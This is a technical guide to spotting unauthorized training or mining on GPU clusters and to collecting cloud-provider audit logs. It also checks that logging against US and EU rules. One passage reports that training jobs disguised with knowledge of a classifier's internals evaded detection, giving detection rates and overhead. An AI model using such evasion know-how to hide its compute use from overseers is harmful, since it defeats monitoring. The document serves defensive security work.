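| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | Other runs of the same programs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | Same GPU, but different AI models |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% detection | Same simulator |

In all five tests, the researchers ran or simulated the workloads themselves, so an operator should expect lower scores on other people's jobs. The operator should test on data from a later month than the training data, and on users whose jobs weren't in the training data.

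### Departures from normal use

Anomaly detection needs no examples of misuse. A common tool is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings and then tries to reconstruct them. After training on normal readings, it reconstructs similar ones well, so a large error means the readings are unusual. *Anomaly Detection using Autoencoders in High Performance Computing Systems* (2018) reports 88% to 96% accuracy. A follow-up, *Online Anomaly Detection in HPC Systems* (2019), gave each node its own model and tested the method on a production supercomputer.

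Accuracy can be a misleading score when anomalies are rare. *RUAD* (2022) covers about 12 million samples from a production supercomputer, of which only about 4,300 were anomalies. A program that labeled every sample normal would have been more than 99.9% accurate without finding any anomalies.

The anomalies in *RUAD* were also hardware and software faults, labeled using the machine's own monitoring system. A cryptocurrency miner on a healthy node would have counted as normal. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) points out that RUAD ignores Slurm's job records and so can't directly separate a fault from a change in workload. A security team, unlike a repair team, is looking for changes in workload and would treat faults as false alarms.

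To detect misuse, an operator should therefore keep a usage history for each user or project rather than each node. Suppose alee's project normally runs jobs of about 4,600 GPU-hours (512 GPUs for nine hours) with little outbound traffic. A job of 12,000 GPU-hours from an unfamiliar login address would stand out. A legitimate new experiment would also stand out, and researchers start those all the time. New users have no history, so an operator would have to compare their jobs with those of similar projects.

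Some unusual behavior is easy to find without machine learning. *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User* (2022) compares programs on a supercomputer's login nodes with the job queue, and identifies 41 users who ran long programs on the login nodes without ever submitting a job. Some may not have known the rules, and the paper suggests education as one possible response.

### Comparing a job with its declared purpose

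At many scientific centers, users list the programs they expect to run when they apply for access. Copos and Peisert note that 10 to 50 applications often make up 60% to 80% of the workload, which makes such a list fairly easy to check. AI researchers change their code every day, so a list of programs would soon be out of date. A declaration of the kind of work, its size and its data would stay accurate longer.

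For example, alee could declare a nine-hour fine-tuning run on 64 nodes that reads one checkpoint and writes one. The operator can then expect regular fabric traffic, a large read near the start and very little outbound data. If the fabric carries no traffic for three hours, the job has probably stalled or is doing something else.

A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the readings don't show whose weights the job is using. The operator still needs the storage log to determine that.

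### Five malicious jobs among 18 million

Suppose a large shared cluster runs 50,000 jobs a day, or 18.25 million a year, and five of them are malicious. A detector catches 90% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

```text
true alerts   = 5 × 0.90           = 4.5 a year
false alarms  = 18,249,995 × 0.01  ≈ 182,500 a year
```

That is 500 false alarms a day, and only about one alert in 40,600 is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the operator needs 14 people each reviewing alerts for six hours every day, including weekends. The reviewers would soon start closing alerts without reading them.

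When misuse is very rare, even a small error rate on ordinary jobs produces far more false alerts than real ones, which is known as the base-rate problem. For one alert in ten to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about two jobs in a million. The classification tests above are far too small to measure a rate that low.

A good published score can also be misleading because misuse is rare. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.4% of the windows the classifier flagged were training, but training made up most of the data. At a facility where 1% of windows were training, about a quarter of the flags would be correct at the same error rates.

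An operator can reduce the false alarms in several ways. One is to exempt jobs whose script and container match versions that staff have already reviewed. Suppose this exempts 90% of jobs, including one of the five malicious ones. Another way is to add a second signal that has the same error rates as the detector but fails for unrelated reasons. The operator could also check only the 50 largest jobs a day, which in this example include three of the malicious ones.

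| Design | False alarms a year | True alerts a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector alone | 182,500 | 4.5 |
| Exempt reviewed code | 18,250 | 3.6 |
| Require a second signal | 1,825 | 4.1 |
| Check only the 50 largest jobs a day | 183 | 2.7 |
| Largest jobs and a second signal | 2 | 2.4 |

The last design is the only one where most alerts are real, but it misses about half of the malicious jobs. It suits an operator who is mainly worried about unauthorized training of large models, and it would be a poor way to find miners, who can use a few GPUs at a time.

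A second signal helps more when it is independent of the first. GPU power and GPU utilization both change when a researcher installs a new version of PyTorch, so they will often be wrong together. If the second signal also fired on 20% of the detector's false alarms, 36,500 false alarms would remain. An outbound transfer or an unfamiliar login is a better second signal, and an external power meter helps against false GPU readings. When Rahman and Tajdari compared GPU counters with a meter at the wall socket, the meter showed heavy processor activity from some disguised workloads that the counters had missed.

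False alarms are easier to manage on a dedicated training cluster. The example cluster runs about 300 jobs a day, so the same detector would raise three false alarms a day, which one person could review in half an hour.

### What NCSA learned from its alerts

Security logs from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois show the same imbalance. *Security Testbed for Preempting Attacks against Supercomputing Infrastructure* (Cao, Kalbarczyk and Iyer, 2024) examines more than 200 successful attacks from 24 years of records. In a sample month, NCSA's monitors raised about 94,000 alerts a day, about 80,000 of them for repeated scans from outside. The most serious alerts, such as those for someone gaining unauthorized privileges, were reliable but usually arrived after the damage was done.

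Sequences of two to four alerts were more useful than single alerts. One pattern, in which an intruder downloads source code, compiles it into the operating system's kernel and erases the traces, appeared in 137 of the attacks. No single step is conclusive, because researchers download and compile code every day.

The arithmetic of the 50,000-job cluster shows why sequences help. Before any alert, there are about 3.65 million ordinary jobs for each malicious one. An independent signal that fires on 90% of malicious jobs and 1% of ordinary ones divides that number by 90:

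| Independent signals that fired | Ordinary jobs for each malicious one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 40,600 |
| 2 | 450 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.06 |

Cao and colleagues use a more elaborate model that updates the probability of an attack as each alert arrives. In a test on live traffic, it detected ransomware before the staff did. The researchers acknowledge that it can't stop an insider who does the damage in one step, or an attack that shares no alerts with past ones.

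Those results are about intrusions, but *Dynamic Factor Graphs for Attack Preemption* (Cao, Kalbarczyk and Iyer, 2025), a set of slides from November 2025, also lists the hijacking of computing resources as a main threat to supercomputers. A newer project, NCSA's *EAGER*, aims to find such misuse by combining Slurm job records with data on utilization, energy and temperature. Its web page lists no publications yet. *Two NSF awards granted to NCSA scientist Phuong Cao* (Smith, 2025) describes a companion project that will let researchers test their detectors on live traffic from a production network, which would address the main weakness of the experiments above.

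### From windows to a whole run

The base-rate calculation assumes one decision per job, but most classifiers make one decision per window. Alee's nine-hour job has about 2,160 windows on each of its 512 GPUs. If one window in a hundred triggered a false alarm, a harmless job of that size would produce about 11,000 false alarms.

Kimpson and colleagues show how to turn many windows into one decision. They compare each five-minute window with 5,000 simulated windows from a facility without a large training run:

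```text
p = (1 + number of those windows that score at least as high) / 5,001
e = 1 / (2√p)
alarm when e₁ × e₂ × e₃ × … exceeds 1,000
```

A median window, with a p of 0.5, multiplies the total by 0.71, while one in the top 1% multiplies it by 5. Five such top windows in a row would raise the total from 1 to 3,125 and trigger the alarm. If no large training run is present, the multiplier e averages at most 1, so the chance that the total ever passes 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

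The guarantee assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. On a real cluster, an ordinary inference job might run for weeks and raise the total in every window, so the operator would need to calibrate the test on the facility's own records.

### Drift and disguise

Classifiers become less accurate as workloads change. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists changes in hardware, software and algorithms among the unsolved problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. Records of normal use also become outdated. According to *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), AI coding agents make many small file operations and revise and resubmit jobs much faster than people do, so a researcher who starts using one may suddenly look like an intruder.

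Drift that causes false alarms is easy to notice because the number of alerts jumps. A drop in detection is much harder to see when there are only five malicious jobs a year. The operator should therefore run harmless test jobs that imitate misuse, and repeat them after each major update. If the detector catches 90 of 100 test jobs, its true detection rate is probably between about 83% and 94%.

Users may also alter a workload to make it look ordinary. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguised training, leaving each one out of the classifier's training data in turn. Detection averaged 92.2% but fell to 42.6% for the hardest family, which was designed using the internals of an earlier version of the classifier. Access to the classifier and its thresholds is therefore worth restricting and logging.

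Disguising a training job takes extra time or computation. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the most effective disguise escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but in a small real test it needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. This overhead should discourage someone training a very large model more than someone running a small job.

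All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for cases where neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted. These measurements give only statistical indications of patterns of use.

### Classification by cloud providers

Some researchers want cloud providers to classify large AI workloads on behalf of regulators. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that a provider first list the few hardware configurations large enough to train a frontier model and ignore everything else. The provider would then verify the identity of customers who use those configurations, ask what they intend to run, check their answers with automated classification and follow up on doubtful cases. This deals with the base-rate problem better than scanning every job would, because it covers fewer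 jobs and checks what customers declare against a second source of evidence.

The proposal also warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high, because a false alarm could lead to a report to a regulator. A customer could also split a run among several providers so that none of them would see its full size. Part of the original motivation has gone, because the US order that required developers to report their largest training runs lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025.

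The other obstacle is confidentiality. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that cloud contracts keep providers from learning exactly what their customers are doing. In interviews for *Governing Through the Cloud*, however, six providers said they often already collect utilization and network data to improve their services. Classifying a workload from such data doesn't require access to the customer's code, prompts or weights.

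Resource-use data can reveal trade secrets to competitors, such as when a company started a large run, how many GPUs it used and how often the run failed. Very detailed power recordings are more sensitive, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered model architectures and even weights from physical measurements. A provider should keep only the features it needs, delete the raw recordings quickly and ask the customer for an explanation before anyone opens a job's files. Asking first also makes sense inside a company, where a reviewer can usually close an alert from the job record without reading another team's code.

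## Getting logs from the provider of a rented GPU cluster

A company that owns its cluster can collect every record described so far, but one that rents has to get some of them from the provider. The type of rental determines which ones. With bare-metal servers, the customer gets whole machines and installs its own software. With virtual machines, the customer controls a simulated computer, and the provider controls the physical host underneath. With managed Kubernetes or Slurm, the provider also runs the control plane. With a managed training service, the customer submits code and data, and the provider runs everything else.

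The table shows who usually holds the original records.

| Records | Bare-metal servers | Virtual machines | Managed Kubernetes or Slurm | Managed training service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host | Customer | Customer inside the virtual machine, provider outside it | Mostly customer | Provider; the customer gets program output |
| Control plane | Customer for jobs, provider for server orders and restarts | Customer for jobs, provider for starting and stopping machines | Provider, with exports | Provider, with a job history |
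| Fabric | Provider; the customer can read its own network cards | Provider; the customer may see some card counters | Provider; the customer can often read card counters | Provider |
| Storage | Customer for local disks, provider for shared storage | Same as bare metal | Same as bare metal | Provider, unless the data is in the customer's own bucket |
| BMC | Provider, unless the contract gives the customer access | Provider | Provider | Provider |
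| Provider staff | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |

Real services don't always fit one column. CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud, runs managed Kubernetes directly on physical servers. It operates the API server, the fabric and the storage systems, and maintains the nodes' operating system image and drivers. Customers are responsible for whatever they run on the nodes. Oracle divides responsibility in a similar way, and Boira Cuevas, who works for the security vendor Sysdig, writes that Oracle's Kubernetes customers are solely responsible for logs and metrics.

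Customers of managed Kubernetes usually can't install an audit policy like the one shown earlier. For example, Google controls the audit logging configuration in its Kubernetes service, GKE, according to Google Cloud's *GKE shared responsibility*. Customers should therefore test whether the provider's policy records reads of Secrets and shells opened in containers.

Customers also can't see some copies of the cluster's data. Oracle backs up the Kubernetes database every 15 minutes, and Oracle's *Support and Shared Responsibilities* notes that customers can't access the backups. That database normally includes the cluster's Secrets. If someone at the provider read a backup, the Kubernetes audit log would have no entry for it, because reading a backup doesn't send a request to the API server.

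### What providers record by default

All eight providers in the table log changes to a customer's account automatically. Kubernetes audit logs vary more.

| Provider | Account activity log | Kubernetes audit log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | On, 90 days | Off |
| Google | On, 400 days | On |
| Microsoft | On, 90 days | Off |
| Oracle | On, 365 days | Administrative changes appear in the account log |
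| CoreWeave | On, 3 months | Available, 3 months |
| Nebius | On | Off |
| Lambda | On, 6 months | Not in the account log's list of events |
| Crusoe | On, 90 days | Available as part of its managed service |

Amazon's customers turn on Kubernetes audit logs for each cluster and pay the usual CloudWatch rates for ingestion and storage, according to EKS Workshop's *Cluster logging*. Azure collects these logs only after the customer chooses a destination for them. Google collects them by default, and Google Cloud says nobody can turn off its log of administrative activity. Google keeps that log for 400 days and most others for 30, according to another company's internal *Log Management Standard*.

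An account log can show who rented a machine but records little of what happened on it. Crusoe's *Audit Logs* gives an example entry for starting a virtual machine, which includes the user's email address, the source address, the machine's name and the times. The log omits SSH sessions and read-only requests. Lambda's log is narrower. The events listed in its *Access and security* include launching a cluster and creating an SSH key, but not signing in, restarting a machine or creating a file system.

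Nebius offers more kinds of logs, but several are off by default, including Kubernetes audit logs and the nodes' system logs. Nebius' *Logs in Managed Service for Kubernetes®* describes the audit logs as covering operations that modify a cluster, so they may omit reads of Secrets even when enabled. Turning on system logs for an existing group of nodes makes Nebius recreate all of those nodes, which could destroy evidence on their local disks. A customer should turn on system logs when it creates the group, because turning them on after a suspected break-in may be worse than leaving them off.

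By default, Nebius doesn't log reads of stored objects. Customers can enable this logging for each bucket, but the feature is in preview, and Nebius asks them to contact support first. One of the feature's two settings logs only actions that change objects, so a customer worried about theft needs the other, which logs reads.

The service also logs at most 1,000 object events per second in each region and drops the rest, according to Nebius' *Quotas in Audit Logs*. If the example cluster restarted by reading a checkpoint in 64 MB pieces, it would make about 229,000 read requests. Spread over one minute, that is about 3,800 a second, and the log would lose nearly three quarters of them. A customer of this size should ask for a higher quota and set an alert that triggers well below it.

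### Delay, retention and export

CoreWeave keeps audit logs and metrics for three months but other logs for only seven days. Its *Service levels and limits* describes these periods as best-effort guidelines. CoreWeave deletes data within one to two days of the limit, so a customer that discovers a break-in after ten days would have no platform or application logs from when it began, unless the customer had exported them.

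Since June 2026, CoreWeave's customers have been able to set up audit log forwarding themselves, according to CoreWeave's *Telemetry Relay self-service*. CoreWeave now lists four exports that customers can configure and send to a web address or an Amazon S3 bucket: console activity, API activity, Kubernetes audit logs and Kubernetes events. Customers still have to ask Support to export platform logs and metrics. The export service may also drop or truncate any log line longer than 100 KB, so customers with very large Kubernetes objects should test whether the logs for those objects arrive complete.

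Nebius' own export is less suited to live monitoring. According to Nebius, it runs once for a chosen time range and writes to a bucket in the same region. A customer can schedule repeated exports or use a third-party connector, such as the one described in Datadog's *Nebius Cloud*, which collects account events, Kubernetes logs and serial console output. The exported files should also be stored outside the Nebius account because, according to Nebius' *Data deletion*, the company deletes a suspended customer's data after 30 days, and an unpaid bill is enough to cause a suspension.

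According to the same document, Nebius keeps its own records of customers' actions for 24 months. These records are for incident response and fraud prevention, so customers may not be able to search them for that long. The terms for Nebius' separate logging service let the company change retention periods.

Providers can also shorten retention. The Swiss provider cloudscale cut its audit log retention to 90 days in 2026 because European privacy rules require companies to delete personal data they no longer need (cloudscale's *Retention period and export of audit logs* (2026)). It considers 90 days enough in most cases and offers an export for customers who want to keep logs longer. But the first upload in the Ding case was 587 days old when Google found it, so a customer relying on any of the retention periods in the table would no longer have had the logs of it.

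Crusoe doesn't charge for its 90-day log, and Nebius offers its audit log service free during the preview, with no guaranteed service level (*Audit logs*, 2025). CoreWeave and Lambda don't list a separate price in their descriptions of their audit logs. Crusoe's and Lambda's descriptions also don't state how long events take to arrive, so a customer has to create a test event and time it.

### When the provider's own staff connect

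Some providers offer records of their employees' access to customers' systems. Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave all require the customer to turn the feature on.

| | Google Access Transparency | Microsoft Customer Lockbox | CoreWeave Support Access Management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Staff access to customer content | A staff request for customer data | A staff request to enter a cluster or server |
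| Record | The action and its justification | The request and the decision on it | The request, the decision and the commands |
| Customer approval | Through a separate feature, Access Approval | Yes | Yes |
| Exceptions | Legal bans on notice, automated systems and others | Emergencies, accidental exposure, legal demands | Written approval if the approval system is down |

According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency & Access Approval*, the reasons for access by Google staff include support requests, outages, legal demands and reviews that Google starts itself, and logs of the access arrive in near real time.

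Google Cloud's Access Transparency logs omit some of the access a customer would most like to know about. *Access Transparency exclusions* says that Google creates no such log if the law forbids it to notify the customer, or if the customer's own permission settings gave a Google employee access. The ordinary audit logs record the second kind of access, but only if the customer has enabled them. Google also creates no Access Transparency log for access by its standard automated systems, whose code goes through authorization and security review.

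GKE customers can check part of this record against a second source. With an optional set of features, GKE logs each network connection and SSH session on the machines that run the customer's control plane. Google Cloud's *Verify Google connections to the GKE control plane* recommends looking for an Access Transparency entry in the 15 minutes before each SSH entry. An SSH session without one needs an explanation. This is a good way to catch mistakes or an employee who bypasses the normal process, but Google produces both logs, so it can't rule out a problem that affects both.

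Microsoft's Lockbox emails the customer's approvers when a Microsoft engineer asks for access. A global administrator has to enable it for the whole organization, and it doesn't cover every Azure service, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft skips the request in emergencies such as a major outage or a security incident. A customer investigating such an incident may therefore find that Microsoft staff gained access without an approval request.

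CoreWeave's version gives the most detail about what an employee did. Employees have no standing access, and approved access lasts eight hours by default. CoreWeave's *Support access management* lists two levels of Kubernetes access: a read-only role that can't see Secrets and a role with full control. On physical servers, employees usually sign in to a shared administrator account, so the host's own log may not identify the individual. The session log includes the commands they ran, and CoreWeave supplies it within 24 hours of a request, for up to 12 months after the session.

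CoreWeave doesn't commit to keeping the records of requests and approvals for customers, so customers have to forward them as they arrive. A request expires after two hours without an answer, and the waiting time doesn't count as downtime under CoreWeave's service guarantees. If a customer's approvers are all in one time zone, a broken node could be left waiting all night.

### How a paid log exposed an email intrusion

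In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China began using forged sign-in tokens to read email in the company's Exchange Online service. They got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, according to a 2024 report by the US Cyber Safety Review Board.

The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June and told Microsoft, which had not detected it. One of the department's alert rules used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when someone opens mail. At that time, only customers with Microsoft's premium audit service could get this log, so equally skilled analysts at an organization on the standard tier could not have written the rule.

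In July 2023, after criticism from the US government, Microsoft agreed to include the log in its standard tier. It also doubled the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. Besides paying for the log, the State Department had to write the rule and respond to its alerts.

GPU customers face much the same choice today. The free, automatic logs mostly cover changes, such as a new machine or a deleted bucket. Stealing a model only requires reading files, but read logs are often optional, charged by volume, or both. Logging checkpoint reads would add very little to the example cluster's bill, so the larger risk is that nobody turns the logging on.

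The intrusion also showed that a provider may itself lack the relevant records. Microsoft could not determine how the hackers got the key they used to forge the tokens, and said it no longer had logs that could show the theft. In September 2024, a fault in Microsoft's log collection software caused more than two weeks of gaps in some customers' security logs.

### Why providers withhold records, and what can replace them

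Privacy is the best reason for a provider to withhold the raw logs of shared equipment. A switch or storage server may carry several customers' traffic, so its log could expose the same trade secrets that resource-use data could. Security is a reasonable argument for hiding network layouts, detection rules and employees' names. Google, for example, redacts the user name in the SSH logs described above.

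Cost is a stronger objection to providing host audit logs and detailed fabric telemetry, which can run to terabytes, than to providing control-plane logs. Ingesting the example cluster's Kubernetes audit log would cost about $1 a day at CloudWatch's list price.

A filtered export solves most of the privacy problem. The provider could send port counters only for the switch ports assigned to the customer, and replace other customers' addresses with random labels that stay the same throughout an investigation. The filter could remove something important by mistake, so the provider should keep the unfiltered data.

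An outside auditor can check how a provider handles records that it can't share. Crusoe has passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, which tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Such an audit is useful when choosing a provider, but a customer can't use it to find out who opened a particular node's console on a given day.

Technical protections can make some missing records less important. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" among users, model owners and data center operators, and recommend confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated from the operator while a program uses it. Attestation can confirm that a machine has this protection, within the limits described earlier. Key-use logs also help if the customer keeps the key service outside the provider's control. The customer still can't learn from these measures who restarted a server or changed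 a fabric partition.

### Terms to put in the contract

A customer renting a cluster as large as the example would probably pay hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which should give it some room to negotiate. It could start with these terms:

1. **Sources.** The provider supplies account activity, Kubernetes requests (including reads of Secrets), object reads and staff access. For the customer's own servers and ports, it also supplies BMC logins, restarts, traffic counters and partition changes.
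2. **Delay.** Sign-ins, staff access and object reads arrive within 5 minutes, and everything else within an hour.
3. **Retention.** The provider keeps its copy for at least two years, and gives 90 days' notice before shortening any period or changing a format.
4. **Notice.** The provider reports suspected access to the customer's data or servers within 24 hours, and any logging gap longer than 10 minutes within one day. It discloses legal demands as soon as the law allows.
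5. **Incident access.** A contact is available at all hours. Within one hour of a request, the provider suspends deletion and stops any repair, reuse or return of the affected servers. It delivers the relevant records within 24 hours, and lets an independent examiner see those it can't share.

The five-minute limit is based on how quickly someone could copy the weights out, since transferring 2 TB takes only 27 minutes at 10 Gb/s. The limit leaves about 20 minutes to respond, so it works best with a bandwidth cap below 10 Gb/s.

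The clause on repairs matters because specialist clouds replace hardware quickly. CoreWeave, for example, automatically takes faulty nodes out of scheduling and handles their repair and return to the vendor. Most customers want this, but a node that crashed during a break-in might be wiped or gone before anyone links the crash to the break-in.

Smaller customers will probably have to accept the standard contract. They can still enable every optional log before the first job, export the logs to a separate account and run a short drill. In the drill, a staff member might read a test Secret, open a shell in a container and download a dummy checkpoint, then check which actions appeared in the SIEM and how long each took to show up.

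### What the provider can't see

On bare metal, the provider knows who pays for the servers, how much power they use and how much traffic passes through its switches. But the customer controls the operating system, so the provider usually has no record of which programs ran, who started them or which files they opened. It could require monitoring software on each server, though a customer with root access could disable it. Confidential computing hides even more from the provider, and it protects the data of dishonest customers as well as honest ones.

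If someone steals a company's cloud password and rents 64 extra servers, the provider sees a valid account, a normal order and busy GPUs. The provider could use the classification methods described earlier to estimate whether the servers were training a model, but only the company can say whether anyone approved the order. Unless the company reads its account log, it may not notice the extra servers until the bill arrives. Having a contact on each side who can answer questions about an order within minutes would help more than another GPU metric.

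A malicious customer can also leave compromised firmware on a server. Guo and Tomlinson warn that full access to a bare-metal server makes attacks on its startup firmware feasible, and that such an attack can survive wiping the operating system and replacing the disk. The provider therefore needs to check each server's firmware between customers and keep the results. The next customer should ask for these results, since its own logs begin only after the server starts.

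## Checking the logging against official requirements

The most detailed US rules on logging apply to federal agencies, not private AI developers. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set them out in memorandum M-26-14, signed on May 22, 2026. The memorandum covers every information system that a civilian agency owns or operates, and any system that a company runs on an agency's behalf. It exempts national security systems and some systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

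An AI developer that runs a training cluster for a civilian agency has to follow M-26-14 on that cluster, but not on its own clusters. M-26-14 is still useful for checking a private cluster because it sets numerical requirements, so an operator can tell whether its logging falls short.

### Why OMB dropped the earlier memorandum

M-26-14 replaced *M-21-31*, a 2021 OMB memorandum that rated agencies in tiers. Even the "basic" tier included event forwarding, a time standard, records of name lookups and plans for monitoring user behavior. It also required agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cold storage, which agencies usually read as 30 months in all.

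In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline for the top tier, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The agencies cited a lack of staff, technical problems and limits on sharing threat information. Vought also gives cost as a reason for the change, writing that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

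The new minimum is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for one year. Neither memorandum applied to Google, but the record of Ding's first upload would have been gone from a one-year archive by the time Google looked for it, and still present in a 30-month archive. OMB objects to the volume of logs, so a cluster operator has no good reason to delete the much smaller records of people and checkpoint access after a year.

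### The baseline and the maturity levels

The baseline lists what an agency must be able to work out from its logs, including the identity behind an operation, the network addresses at both ends of a connection, changes to privileges and equipment, and the amount of data affected by an incident. It also includes data that someone "accessed, modified, or destroyed". Access is the important one for weight theft, since copying a checkpoint doesn't change it. Lustre's default changelog, which omits file opens, would not meet the access requirement, and neither would the default settings of the big cloud object stores.

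M-26-14 then scores each system on five elements. A system that misses level 1 in an element gets level 0 for it.

| Element | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assets in a central inventory | 70% | 80%, updated daily | 90%, updated daily | 95%, updated daily |
| Listed assets with the required logs | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Baseline covered by alerts | Under 50% | 50–70% | At least 70% | At least 95% |
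| Retention | 6 months retrievable | 12 months retrievable | 3 months searchable, 12 retrievable | 6 months searchable, 12 retrievable |
| Protection of logs | Stored | Encrypted at rest | Also encrypted in transit and regularly hashed | Also temporary access and two approvals for disposal |

The lowest element sets the overall score, so a system with four elements at level 4 and one at level 1 is at level 1. This stops an agency from using good encryption to make up for missing logs.

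The retention row doesn't match the baseline, which requires six searchable months. Level 3 requires only three, and six are required only at level 4. Barmettler (2026) warns in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* that this is easy to misread. He writes for Swish, which sells readiness assessments to agencies. An agency could reach level 3 on time with three searchable months and still breach the memorandum.

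The deadlines run from August 20, 2026, when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published its Logging Reference Architecture. This was the last day M-26-14 allowed for publication.

| Days after publication | Date | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | November 18, 2026 | Submit a logging plan |
| 120 | December 18, 2026 | Level 1 in every element |
| 180 | February 16, 2027 | Level 2 in every element |
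| 320 | July 6, 2027 | Level 3 in every element |

Level 4 has no deadline. CISA must review the architecture at least once a year, and after each update, agencies have 30 days to revise their plans and 120 days to meet level 3 again.

### CISA's advice

The main advice in CISA's architecture is to decide what an investigator will need to find out, then choose the records, storage and protections that make this possible, and finally check that the result works. The architecture doesn't prescribe products. According to Barmettler, CISA warns repeatedly that an agency can connect a log source and still be unable to use it, because events arrive late, fields are missing or the data is stored where nobody can search it.

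Several of CISA's recommendations to agencies suit a training cluster. CISA recommends collecting records as close as possible to the system where the event occurs, which for a checkpoint read is the storage system. It also recommends keeping searchable data, retrievable data, and evidence that nobody can change in separate categories. For AI systems, it says agencies should log prompts, outputs, the decisions and actions of agents, and the lineage of models. Help Net Security reports that when an agency uses AI to analyze logs, CISA treats the output as derived data and wants it linked to the original record.

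*CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CISA encourages critical infrastructure operators and state and local governments to compare their logging with the architecture. A private AI developer can make the same comparison, but nobody will check the results.

### NIST's overlay for supercomputers

NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* is a closer fit for the hardware. An overlay adapts a general list of security controls to one kind of system. Guo, Licata and colleagues published the final version on May 4, 2026. It starts from NIST's moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls to supercomputers, including those that train AI models. Private organizations may use it voluntarily.

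The 2025 draft by Guo and colleagues has special advice for five controls in NIST's audit family:

| Control | Subject | Advice for supercomputers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AU-2 | Choice of events | Remove duplicates, and drop events only where the risk is tolerable |
| AU-3 | Content of records | Log in most detail in the management zone |
| AU-4 | Storage for logs | Expect sudden growth, and plan for it when buying equipment |
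| AU-5 | Logging failures | Warn staff early, before the logging system overflows |
| AU-11 | Retention | Set different periods by sensitivity and usefulness |

The draft gives no retention period in months and does not change the general list's controls for reviewing, time-stamping and protecting logs. Its starting point, the moderate baseline, is modest. NIST's high baseline adds a time-correlated audit trail across the whole system, log storage on a separate system and cryptographic protection of logs, all of which would help in a theft investigation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends building an overlay for AI training on the high baseline.

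The draft ranks the four zones, with storage and computing last. Guo and colleagues took this ranking from CISA's guide to M-21-31, and OMB rescinded that memorandum 18 days after NIST finalized the overlay. Anyone applying the final text should check for any references to M-21-31 and use M-26-14 instead. The new memorandum doesn't rank zones and directs CISA to emphasize an agency's most valuable assets and the systems where a breach would do the most harm, which in a training cluster surely include the checkpoint store.

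The ranking makes sense against an intruder who wants control of the machine, because the management servers give control of everything else. It works badly against a thief who wants a copy of the model. Under the draft's access rules, users can't log in to a storage server, but they can reach the data through a mounted file system. They need no further authorization after the first sign-in, so a thief with a valid account would face no separate control on the checkpoints. The access zone's log would record the sign-in, and the management zone's log would record the job. Only the two lowest-ranked zones could show which files the thief opened, through the storage log or a file-access log on the node itself.

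The draft's advice on backups describes intermediate results as having "little innate value", which may explain why the draft puts storage so low. That description is fair for a weather simulation, where a half-finished run is worth nothing to anyone else. A checkpoint is also an intermediate result, but it may be a working copy of the most valuable thing the company owns. The Foundation for American Innovation rightly recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. An operator can do so and still follow NIST's text, which tells organizations to allocate logging resources according to risk.

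### Laws, voluntary standards and proposals

Two laws reach private developers directly, and neither has a list of required logs.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its security appendix lists a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased model parameters, alerts when someone copies parameters to an unmanaged device, and intrusion detection on all networks and devices. A signatory has five days after learning of the model's involvement to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights. It also has to keep its documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, which helps only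 if the logs still exist when the company learns of the incident.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer, but the developer chooses the measures. A company could therefore be fined for failing to log every checkpoint read only if it had promised to do so. The law's duty to report stolen weights within 15 days applies only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

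ETSI, a European standards body, published a voluntary standard for AI security, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard requires the operator of an AI system to log system and user actions for compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities, and recommends analyzing those logs for anomalies. It is broad enough to cover a chatbot as well as a training cluster. It doesn't specifically require logging file reads or set a retention period.

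RAND's five security levels are a research proposal that classifies defenses by the attacker they should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. The amount a company logs doesn't determine whether it meets a level. RAND's table of controls for model weights has no entry for logging access to the weights.

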